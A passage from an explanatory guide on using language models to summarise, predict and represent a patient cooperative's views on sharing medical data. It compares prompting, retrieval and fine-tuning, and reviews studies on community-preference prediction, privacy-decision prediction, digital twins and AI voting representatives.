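A summary can link each claim to the comments behind it, as VoicesView does for council meetings. The links help readers catch invented claims and overgeneralisations, such as a claim about "members" that cites only three comments. Readers can't catch omissions this way unless the system also lists the comments that no claim cites. For the first draft about the drug firm, that list would contain 18 comments, including all 12 objections.

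There is only weak evidence that links help. Users of the Department for Transport's tool liked being able to trace a final theme back through the tool's earlier steps, but the department surveyed only 15 people, and their approval doesn't show that they caught more errors.

Counting the comments that take each position makes overgeneralisation harder, because readers who see "48 of 100" know that the other 52 did not take that position. The counts are accurate only if the comments are sorted correctly. In the department's blind test, which used themes people had already written, the tool found 90% of the correct tags, and 71% of the tags it assigned were correct. If those averages held for the profit objection, the tool would tag about 15 comments, of which about 11 would belong there. Some users also found that it misread the sentiment of a response, so it could count an objection as support.

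The department's tool shows confidence intervals with the counts, but these reflect how much the counts would vary with a different sample of responses and don't account for wrong tags. With only 100 comments, a person should check every tag. The department's reviewers took between one and five hours to review themes against 100 responses. The counts describe comments, so "12 of the 100 comments" should never be reported as "12% of members".

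The cooperative could also ask for a separate summary of dissent, so that the 12 objections aren't lost among the 82 comments in favour. The department's tool can list themes separately for people who agree and people who disagree. It also looks for rare points that might matter to policy, which the department calls "golden insights". About 90% of the rare points on officials' final lists came from the tool, but again the officials had seen its suggestions first. Neither evaluation compared a separate summary of dissent with a single overall summary, so the case for a separate one rests mainly on common sense. A separate page might make 12 objections look like half the community, so it should state how many comments it covers.

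Several passes over the material may reduce omissions further. The department's tool reads the responses in batches, repeats this in a different random order, and merges the resulting themes. In the evaluation, repeated passes improved the list of themes. In DeliberationBank, average scores rose until a summary covered about 100 opinions and then levelled off, which is another reason to avoid giving a model thousands of comments at once.

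Finally, the people whose comments were summarised can check the summary. The cooperative could send the draft to all 100 commenters and ask, "Can you find your view here, and is it as strong as you made it?" They would be more likely than a judge model to notice a softened objection. The ratings in DeliberationBank come close to this kind of check, but participants judged summaries of other people's opinions and couldn't correct the text, so the experiment didn't test whether such corrections work. Some commenters won't reply, and the committee shouldn't take their silence as approval. It can check the summary against their comments itself.

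## Choosing between prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

The asthma cooperative now has a charter, the minutes of 40 past decisions and a growing file of members' comments. No language model has been trained on any of it, because the cooperative is small and its papers are private. Before a model can judge the drug firm's offer, the cooperative has to give it this material. The cooperative can put everything in the prompt, use retrieval to put only the relevant passages there, or fine-tune the model.

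### How each method works

If everything goes in the prompt, the cooperative must send the whole file again with each proposal, because the model retains nothing between prompts. Each question takes more computation as the file grows.

Retrieval adds a search. The system that Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, built is typical:

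1. Software cuts the documents into overlapping passages of several hundred words.
2. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The software does the same to the question and finds the 20 passages with the closest numbers.
4. Another model compares those 20 with the question directly, and the best four go into the prompt.

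The search can fail without anyone noticing. The drug firm's offer never mentions a sale, so a search based on it might find the minutes about an inhaler manufacturer and miss the clause that forbids selling data. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that a model given the wrong passage will quote it faithfully.

Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, each time making the desired text in an example slightly more likely. The examples can be raw text, such as the charter, or pairs of a question and its correct answer, such as a past proposal and the committee's decision.

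Adjusting every weight in a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. If one such matrix, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can instead use two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns:

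adapted weights = W + B × A

Training changes only A and B, which together have 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than the full weight matrix. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* gives the usual reduction as a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small loss in quality.

Since A and B are separate from W, the cooperative can restore the original model by deleting them. It can't delete just one member's remark from A and B, because every training example adjusts the same numbers. The sure way to remove the remark is to train new matrices without it.

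| Method | Main cost | What a committee can't see | How to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the prompt | The model reads the full text for every question | How much weight each passage had | Edit the text |
| Retrieval | Building and maintaining the search | Relevant passages that the search missed | Edit the passage or improve the search |
| Fine-tuning | Preparing examples and training the model | Which examples led to the verdict | Change the examples and train again |

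### Training on documents

Direct comparisons mostly suggest that having a model read a charter once conveys its contents better than training the model on it.

Yang and colleagues tested how well three small models could answer multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which took place after the models' original training. Each question required combining several facts and had four options, so guessing would get 25% right.

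| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new material | 28% | 28% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned on the raw text | 32% | 33% | 39% |
| Retrieval from the text | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | 81% | 83% | 88% |

Training on the raw text hardly helped. The published settings suggest that training may have cut off most of each passage, so the true gain could be larger, but retrieval did much better.

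Training on questions and answers did best, though it had advantages a community could not easily reproduce. One model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions from the same passages, so the two sets probably covered many of the same facts. Training also gave the models practice in the test's format. To train a model this way, the cooperative would need thousands of questions about its charter with correct answers. If a model wrote the answers, its interpretation of "sale" would enter the training data before any member had discussed the word.

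*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, which it could not already know. In one test, the documents gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, and the questions gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the documents were in the prompt, and almost always wrong after being fine-tuned on them. Prompting also did better, by smaller margins, when the model had to combine two statements to reach a conclusion.

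A charter often requires that kind of combination. Suppose one clause forbids the sale of data and a later amendment defines a sale as any exchange for something of value. To recognize that the drug firm's offer breaks the rule, the model must connect the two, which seems more likely when both are in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model write out what followed from the documents, then adding those conclusions to the training data. The fine-tuned model then often did as well as the prompted one or better. A community using this method would need someone to check each conclusion.

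A theoretical result in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) supports the same conclusion. If all the material fits in the prompt, fine-tuning on it can add at most what the model fails to use from the prompt. A charter of a few pages fits easily, so training could at most correct the model's misreadings of it.

Developers do train written principles into models, but the process is elaborate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one version. A model first generates documents about the rules in various settings, and the developers fine-tune on those. They then fine-tune on questions to which a rule applies, keeping only answers consistent with the rules. Finally, another model scores each new answer against the rules, and the developers use that score as the reward for further training. An asthma cooperative that did this would train its model on the scoring model's interpretation of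 the charter.

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and Haque, 2026) uses only prompting. The model answers with the principles in its prompt, evaluates and criticises its answer, and then revises it. Bell and colleagues report that this made answers follow the principles significantly better, including principles quite unlike those the model's developers had emphasised.

A written set of principles changes some kinds of judgement more than others. *MedConstBench* (2026) compared ten models' answers on medical ethics under four different constitutions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed the most, while scores for beneficence, or doing good, were high from the start and barely changed. A charter may likewise have the most effect where the community's values differ from the model's default judgements.

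### Training on votes

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from a different kind of material, Reddit comments. Reddit is a website of discussion forums where users vote comments up or down. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 of these forums, covering games, science, politics, advice, and questions and answers. The models had to tell valued comments from those that were not valued. A comment counted as valued if its score was in the top 5% for its forum, and as not valued if it was in the bottom 70%. They left out the comments in between and used equal numbers of the two kinds.

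They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen valued comment higher than a randomly chosen comment that wasn't valued. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, prompt with three labelled examples | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, prompt with the forum's description and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
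| Small language models, fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained for each forum | 0.69 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned for each forum | 0.74 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, a type of model that reads text and produces a score instead of writing a reply. It is far smaller than GPT-4o. Reasoning didn't help. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its result from 0.58 to 0.56, and GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, did worst.

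A model with an AUROC of 0.74 would rank a proposal that members would accept above one they would refuse in 74 of 100 such pairs. A data committee using the model would still need a cut-off score for approval. If the scores of both kinds of proposal follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that lets through 10% of the proposals members would refuse also lets through only about 36% of those they would accept. The model might help the committee choose which proposals to read first, but it isn't accurate enough to approve or reject them.

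Real proposals could be harder still to judge, because they include middling cases such as the drug firm's offer, and Goyal and colleagues removed such cases. ModernBERT's AUROC rose to 0.79 when they defined valued comments as the top 1%, and fell to 0.70 when they used the top 10%.

With plain prompting, the language models missed over 80% of the valued comments. The prompt's wording may be part of the reason. The models were asked whether a comment would be in the top 5%, although half the test comments were, so a model that applied that threshold literally would nearly always answer no. The prompted models also answered only "high" or "low", while ModernBERT gave a probability, and a two-grade scale usually produces a lower AUROC. But the small fine-tuned models also answered "high" or "low" and still beat the prompted ones.

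The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, joking or mildly profane comments that the forum's members had liked. It seemed to apply a general idea of a good comment, but tastes differed between forums. Polite and supportive language predicted approval in advice forums and disapproval in gaming forums. A model judging data uses would make the equivalent mistake if it approved whatever a typical university ethics board would approve.

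### What the models learned from

Goyal and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on members' votes, using up to 4,000 labelled comments per forum, with models given only a prompt containing a short description of the forum and at most three labelled examples. They conclude that recognising a community's preferences takes training on that community and not just better prompts. This is broader than their experiment supports, because they did not test prompts containing 40 or 400 past votes, or models trained on a forum's written rules. The result is therefore a good reason to consider training on past decisions if a community has thousands of them, but it provides little evidence about training on a charter.

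It's also unclear how much of what the models learned was specific to one community. ModernBERT scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 forums together and averaged 0.74 when trained on each separately. The pooled version had about 15 times as many examples, which may have made up for the lost local detail. The difference was larger for logistic regression, which scored 0.65 pooled and 0.69 separately.

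Upvotes are a weak proxy for values. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a comment's score depends partly on when it appeared, how visible it was and how others had already voted. Upvoting also takes little effort and commits the voter to nothing, whereas approving a data use exposes real people's records. Someone can upvote a cynical joke about drug companies and still want the clinic to have the diagnostic model.

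The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models are much weaker than today's strongest. No one seems to have rerun the test with newer ones. Better models might narrow the gap, but the task depends on facts about a community that may not be in the prompt, and general ability can't supply those facts.

### Recognising a community and predicting its choices

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 6,919 Reddit communities, many of them much smaller than the 15 forums in VASTU. Each model received a profile of the community, a post and about four replies, and had to pick the reply that the community preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o and about 25% for guessing. Lin and Wei had to estimate the votes because Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against, so some of the "correct" answers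 may be wrong.

The models were much better at a different task, identifying which community had produced a given pattern of votes. GPT-4o did this correctly 84% of the time. But it kept 92% of that accuracy when the researchers hid the votes and left only the text, so it was mostly recognising what people talked about. A model could likewise recognise that a set of minutes came from a patient group without being able to predict what the patients would refuse.

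Lin and Wei gave models three kinds of profile: basic facts about the forum, a summary written by a model, and the raw conversation. The raw conversation worked best for every model they compared, which is another reason to give a model the original comments when they fit in the prompt. Accuracy was also lower for communities with fewer subscribers. Large forums probably appear more often in the text models originally learned from, and a private cooperative of 1,000 members wouldn't appear there.

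Newer models have been no more reliable at predicting how a community reacts to a particular event. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to write comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 as members of 207 Reddit communities, then compared the attitude and tone of these comments with those of 9,947 real ones. One type of prompt didn't mention the community, another named it, and a third also included the community's description of itself and told the model to reason step by step.

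Naming the community made estimates of its average attitude much more accurate but helped far less with single articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the attitude of the real reactions for 59% of articles without the name and 63% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 63% to 62%. Disagreement within a community limits how high these figures can go, and even the most upvoted real comment matched only 68% of the time.

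The effect also varied by community. With the name in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tone of 95 communities better than it did with no information, and that of 75 worse. With the description and reasoning added, it matched 88 better and 88 worse. Wen and colleagues don't claim to know which kinds of community are matched worse, so a cooperative can't assume that a method that works on average will work for it.

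A committee decides on one proposal at a time, so an accurate profile of a community's average views is not much use to it. A model might learn from the minutes that asthma patients are wary of companies and reject the drug firm's offer for that reason, even though a permanent licence would have won most of them over.

An earlier study shows how much depends on whether a model already knows the community. He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Community-Cross-Instruct*, had GPT-4o read comments from eight political and diet forums and write questions with each forum's likely answer. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model on these, then tested them on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had also written. On political topics absent from the training data, GPT-3.5 scored as follows:

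| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Retrieval of 300 comments | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 63% |
| The forum's name in the prompt | 64% |
| Fine-tuning and the name | 67% |

Fine-tuning beat retrieval, but so did naming the forum in the prompt, because GPT-3.5 had already learned something about r/Conservative and r/Liberal in training. Naming the asthma cooperative would not help, because a model would have learned nothing about it. Retrieval may also do better now, because Llama often replied to the long prompts with irrelevant text and today's models handle long prompts much better. GPT-4o wrote both the training data and the answer key, so a fine-tuned model could score higher by learning how GPT-4o portrays a forum. He et al. list this as a limitation.

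### Side effects of training and of examples

Members of most communities disagree about something, and training a model to favour one side can make it worse at representing the other. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. Each training run favoured the same side in every dilemma.

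Dierking and colleagues deliberately gave their models one-sided training. The models soon chose the favored side on nearly all new questions, even on subjects that the training had left out. With more training, they became worse at answering from the other side when the prompt told them to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer belonged to the other side. Extra training on identifying the two sides restored much of the lost ability. Commercial models, by contrast, learn from a broader mix.

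A committee's record could be as one-sided as the council votes in California, and a model fine-tuned on that record might do poorly if the committee asked it to present the case of the 12 members who object to the firm's profit.

Training on members' survey answers could have uneven effects. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) fine-tuned three small models on answers to a survey about values and tested whether their judgements of personal disputes moved in the same direction. On average they did, by 18.5% for Qwen3 8B but only 5.1% for Falcon3 7B. Some values, such as security and benevolence, carried over in all three models, and conformity carried over in none. A cooperative that trained a model on a values survey would have to check whether each value influenced the model's verdicts.

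Putting past decisions in the prompt creates a risk that the model will copy one instead of applying the community's values. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and the rule suggested another. About a third of the models tended to copy the example. A model could therefore approve the drug firm's offer because the last decision in the prompt was an approval. The committee can check for this by shuffling the decisions, or removing the most similar one, and asking again. If the verdict changes with the order, the committee shouldn't rely on it.

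### A choice for the asthma cooperative

If the cooperative's charter runs to 5,000 words and each of the 40 decisions to 500, the total is 25,000 words, which fits in the prompt of a current model. The cooperative should put all of this text in the prompt, with the date, the outcome and the committee's reasons for each decision. Then there is no risk that a search misses the clause on sale, and an amendment to the charter takes effect as soon as somebody updates the text.

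Retrieval makes sense for the rest, such as years of meeting transcripts, members' comments and 1,000 signed consent forms. The committee should see which passages the search returned. It should also run more than one search for each proposal, including searches for words the applicant has avoided. For the drug firm, those would include "sale", "payment" and "profit".

Fine-tuning isn't worth it yet, because the charter is short enough to read in full and 40 decisions are too few to train on. The forums in VASTU supplied up to 100 times as many examples, and Lampinen and colleagues note that good results from fine-tuning often take hundreds to thousands. The cooperative's 1,000 members can't easily make up the difference. If each voted on the same 20 invented proposals, the cooperative would have 20,000 votes but only 20 proposals, and a model needs many different proposals to learn what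 makes one acceptable.

A federation of cooperatives might one day collect several thousand decisions, if their members agreed to share them. It could then train a small model and compare it with a prompted one on proposals new to both. The trained model would learn the patterns in those records, so if committees had made the decisions, it would predict what committees would decide, not what members would. An encoder like ModernBERT would return only a score. The score could show a committee that a proposal resembles ones that other cooperatives refused, but the committee would still have to find the reason and explain it to the applicant.

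## Modelling individual members from what they say

The asthma cooperative's charter and minutes describe it as a whole, but it could start from its 1,000 members instead. Each member would write a few sentences about how they want others to use their records, or answer questions in an interview. For each new proposal, the cooperative would give a language model each member's words in a separate prompt and have it predict whether that member would accept. The cooperative would then count the predictions.

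A single verdict for the whole community can hide the 12 members who object to the drug firm's profit. Predicting each member's decision separately would show how many people object and who they are, without a new survey for every proposal. But the count is only useful if a model can predict a person's decision from what they have said, and if its errors aren't all in the same direction.

### Predicting decisions about phone data

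The closest test on data access concerns smartphones. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to imagine setting up an assistant that would decide which apps could use their location, contacts, camera and so on. Participants answered four questions about their attitude to sharing personal information, which took most of them about eight minutes, and each person's answers formed a "privacy statement". Each participant then considered 52 requests from well-known apps. This produced 14,682 decisions to allow or deny access, excluding answers such as "not sure".

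Six models first judged the requests without any privacy statements. They agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of requests, and GPT-4.1 did best. Individuals were harder to match because people disagreed with each other, and a model that gives everyone the majority's answer is wrong about everyone in the minority. Of 15 requests that the researchers considered a matter of personal preference, only four had more than three quarters of participants on the same side.

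The researchers then gave two of the models each participant's privacy statement.

| | GPT-4o, no statement | GPT-4o, with statement | Mistral, no statement | Mistral, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the person's decision | 66% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Allowed what the person denied | 16% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Denied what the person allowed | 17% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| Worst match with any one person | 38% | 22% | 27% | 17% |
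| Best match with any one person | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

For comparison, a program that denied every request would have matched about 56% of decisions. The statements raised the average only slightly, but their effect on individual people ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33.

Groschupp and colleagues looked at the ten people the statements helped most and the ten they hurt most. Those who were helped had strong views and acted on them. One wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs". Some of those who were hurt had written a strict statement and then allowed most requests, or the reverse. Others in that group had written a balanced statement and made mixed choices. Twenty people is a small group, but researchers have long observed that people say they value privacy and then give their data away, which is called the privacy paradox.

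Better statements might not solve this. Longer ones helped a little, and it made no clear difference whether participants filled in a form or talked to a chatbot. Adding eight of a person's own decisions to the prompt made the model more cautious but lowered its agreement with that person by about one point.

### Errors that add up

The error rates in the table also show that a count of predicted decisions would lean towards refusal. With the privacy statements, GPT-4o denied about 64% of requests and Mistral about 73%, while participants denied about 56%. If 450 of the cooperative's members would refuse the drug firm, an eight-point lean like GPT-4o's would raise the count to 530 and reverse the majority. Wrongly refusing a request does less harm than wrongly approving one, but it could leave the clinic without its diagnostic model.

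A model can also leave uncertain cases to the person. Groschupp and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. When they required 100% confidence to allow a request and 50% to deny one, the model decided 64% of requests and never allowed one that the participant had denied.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o denied about 64% of requests in total and apparently approved none at this setting. Of the decisions it made, 30% blocked something the participant would have allowed. A cooperative using the same setting would refuse some requests automatically and still have to ask its members about all the others.

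### When people change their minds

The participants also saw up to eight of GPT-4o's decisions, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed. In 611 cases, either the model or the participant had allowed a request that the other had denied. On reflection, participants preferred the model's choice 49% of the time, rejected it 42% of the time and were unsure in the rest. They accepted its decision about 60% of the time when it had been stricter than they were, but only 27% of the time when it had been more lenient.

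Participants read only the model's reasons, and nobody argued for their original choice, so the result doesn't establish that the model understood people better than they understood themselves. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive. The difference between 60% and 27% suggests that participants weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read, though being strict may also have seemed the responsible answer in a study about privacy. A fairer test would give some participants equally good reasons for the opposite decision.

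The 49% does show that first answers are often not firm, so a model's score depends heavily on what its decisions are compared with. For requests that the researchers considered clearly unnecessary, GPT-4o's decisions matched 55% of participants' first choices. The estimated match rises to 79% when it includes decisions that participants came to accept. The score was 87% against the researchers' own rule that such requests should be denied.

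These three scores correspond roughly to members' views, their considered decisions and the text. The second is a poor substitute for a considered decision, because reading one argument from a model is very different from spending two evenings questioning the drug firm and a doctor. If the cooperative showed members a model's reasons and then counted their agreement as proof of accuracy, a more persuasive model would look more accurate. The cooperative should record what each member thought before and after reading the reasons.

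The same caution applies to the researchers' overall estimate that GPT-4o was right in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of request. They counted a decision as right if it matched the participant's first choice, if the participant later accepted it, or if their rule supported it.

Phone permissions are in some ways an easier case than the drug firm's offer. Models learn a lot about popular apps in training, and a user can withdraw a permission in seconds. The drug firm's contract would be new to the model, and nobody could be sure of getting the records back. The decisions in the experiment were also hypothetical. When participants had granted an app access on their own phones, they allowed the same access in the experiment 77% of the time.

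### Simulations from long interviews

A model might do better with more than eight minutes of material. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each person's transcript and answered survey questions as that person.

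The first version of this work became well known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this was not the share of answers the model got right. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked everyone again two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by each person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's consistency

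If someone repeats 80% of their answers when asked again and the model matches 68% of their answers, the normalised accuracy is 85% (68 divided by 80). A model given only demographic facts such as age, race and sex reached about 70%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a later version in which interviews had a smaller lead over demographics, at 83% to 74%.

The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports plain accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

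| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 60% |
| Demographic facts | 60% |
| Person's other survey answers | 69% |
| Interview | 69% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 73% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 80% |

The short paragraphs in which people described their background and personality were no more useful than knowing the most common answer. A cooperative that asked members to "tell us a bit about yourself" might therefore learn nothing about how they would vote. But it wouldn't necessarily need a two-hour interview with every member. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67%.

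Part of the benefit came from people having nearly answered some of the survey questions in their interviews. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A member's life story may not mention drug companies, so the interviewer would have to ask about them.

Interviews didn't help predict choices about money. Participants played five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on the interview and survey together were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and the values they express, but not how they behave when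 something is at stake. A member who sincerely calls herself generous with her data may still refuse when offered a real contract.

### Digital twins and new questions

Researchers often call a model of one particular person a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions. They then ran 19 studies in which the people and their twins answered the same, largely new questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring algorithms.

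Accuracy in these studies depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. The correlation instead measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
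|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| None, language model | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographic facts alone. They helped the model rank people, but only weakly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual. A model can achieve a low average error by giving everybody roughly the average answer.

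The twins' errors also leaned in particular directions. They rated online advertising targeted at them as less intrusive on their privacy than the real people did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. If the cooperative's 1,000 simulated members were all a little too relaxed about data, adding up their answers would not cancel the error. The phone models instead leaned towards refusal, so the cooperative can't assume which way the errors will lean and would need to compare predictions with real answers. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

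For a community the size of the cooperative, a small survey looks better than a thousand simulations. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer was about as far from the true average as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. They also found that an ordinary statistical model trained on about 180 real answers to the question could rank people as well as the twins did. If the cooperative instead asked 180 members chosen at random, and all of them replied, it would know the share in favour to within about seven percentage points.

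Park and colleagues probably got better results mainly because of the material they used. Newer models may also have helped, but Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro too, and neither did better than GPT-4.1. Over half of the twins' 500 answers came from personality tests, which are little help in predicting whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. Park and colleagues asked about subjects closer to what people had discussed. With the interview and survey answers, their model's answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and a generic simulation's 64%, so it was using the personal material. A cooperative would do best to ask members directly about companies, payment and privacy.

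### Members who have said nothing

Suppose 300 members never write a statement. The cooperative knows their age, sex and address, and might ask a model to answer as "a 60-year-old woman with asthma". Park and colleagues found that simulations built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61%. So the cooperative would mostly be counting the model's default answer 300 times.

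Such prompts can also misrepresent the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. On questions about life in America and political issues, the models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers, most consistently for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

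Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so when a text mentions blind people, the writer may well be someone else. Training also rewards a model for producing likely text, which makes unusual answers rare. The researchers call this lack of variety flattening. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave 100 answers as members of one group, they tended to cover only three of five possible positions, and nearly every group of real people gave more varied answers.

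Their remedies helped only partly. Using a name common among Black Americans instead of the words "Black man" or "Black woman" often brought answers closer to those of real group members. Raising the temperature added variety, but GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before it matched the variety of human answers.

These were 2023 models, but Wang and colleagues argued that newer ones trained in the same way would have the same faults. Results from Claude Opus 5.5 partly support this. Given only demographic facts, it produced survey answers with 70% of the real spread. Adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%. Individual material therefore reduces flattening, but only for members who have provided some. The 300 others belong in a separate column marked "unknown", or on a list of people to telephone.

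### Representatives that vote

A simulation predicts what a person would say, while a digital representative also speaks or votes in that person's place. It doesn't have to imitate the person exactly, as long as the group reaches the decision it would have reached with the person present. If 620 of the cooperative's members oppose a proposal, their representatives can make quite a few mistakes without changing the result, but if 510 oppose it, eleven mistaken votes in favour would reverse it.

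*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes trying this with people who own shares through investment funds. Fund managers usually vote on their behalf without knowing what they want. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy in a pilot, only 2% of those eligible did. Investors would instead describe their views, and a model would estimate the probability that each investor would support a given motion. The fund would then add up the probabilities, weighted by the size of each holding.

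Rounding each member's estimate to "yes" or "no" before adding them up can greatly change the predicted vote. If the model gave each of the cooperative's 1,000 members a 45% chance of accepting the drug firm's offer, adding the probabilities would predict 450 votes in favour, while rounding first would predict none.

Fulay and colleagues hope that representatives could eventually predict people's considered decisions, meaning how they would vote if they had more time and knowledge, but they have not tested this. In the case of the drug firm's offer, statements written before the two meetings would not have mentioned the three-year licence. Fulay and colleagues also warn that models may represent some groups less accurately than others, and that shareholders may disengage once a model votes for them.

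### Saying too little to a representative

Even a perfect model would be limited by what people bother to tell it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this with a mathematical game between two people. Each has a true position on a scale, and the model starts from a default based on people in general. A representative's expected position is a mixture of the two:

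representative's position = w × member's true position + (1 − w) × default

The weight w is 0 if the member reveals nothing and 1 if she reveals everything. It rises as she says more, but each extra detail adds less and takes more effort to explain. The group's decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each member wants a decision close to her own position without spending too much effort.

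Suppose 0 means "never share records with companies", 100 means "always share", and the model's default is 60. The mother whose son has asthma is at 10, and her neighbour is at 40. She explains her view at length, so w, the weight on her own view, is 0.8 and her representative's position is 20. He says nothing, so his representative stays at 60. The decision is the average of the representatives' positions, 40, which is what he wanted, so he has no reason to speak. But the average of the two members' true positions is 25.

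The neighbour can leave the explaining to the mother because both are more cautious than the model's default. Chen and colleagues find that people on opposite sides of the default reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away from their own view. Representatives therefore come closer to the real group decision when members are on opposite sides. It is worrying when nearly everyone in a community shares an objection that the default lacks, because each member may assume that others will mention it. The representatives will then sound more willing to allow the data use than the members are.

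The game has only two players, a single scale and no experimental data. A real cooperative might also vote instead of averaging. With 1,000 members, though, each would probably be more tempted to leave the explaining to someone else. Asking everyone the same specific question, such as "Would you let a company profit from your records?", would make answering easier and make it harder to leave out an objection.

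### Returning to the member

Representatives could also check with the people they represent. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, describe Habermolt, a public website that they launched in 2026 for this purpose:

1. An AI agent interviews a person and stores what it learns.
2. The agent joins discussions in which it is confident that it can represent the person.
3. Agents propose statements that the group might agree on, and each agent ranks them. The highest-ranked statement wins.
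4. The person can return at any time and edit what the agent said. The site then works out the result again.

The last step could catch many of the errors in this section, including vague statements, changed minds and answers that came from the model's default. But it depends on people coming back, and Low and Duys found that persuading them to return was at least as hard as representing them accurately or combining their views. They tried an email that highlighted the position the person was most likely to disagree with. They think people return only if the outcome matters to them. A cooperative may therefore have an advantage over a public website, since the medical records are its members' own.

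The interview can also influence the view it is meant to record. Low and Duys describe a parent who leans towards a proposed social media ban for under-15s when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. An agent that asked the asthma patients only about better diagnosis would produce many supporters for the drug firm. The cooperative could have members approve the interview questions in advance.

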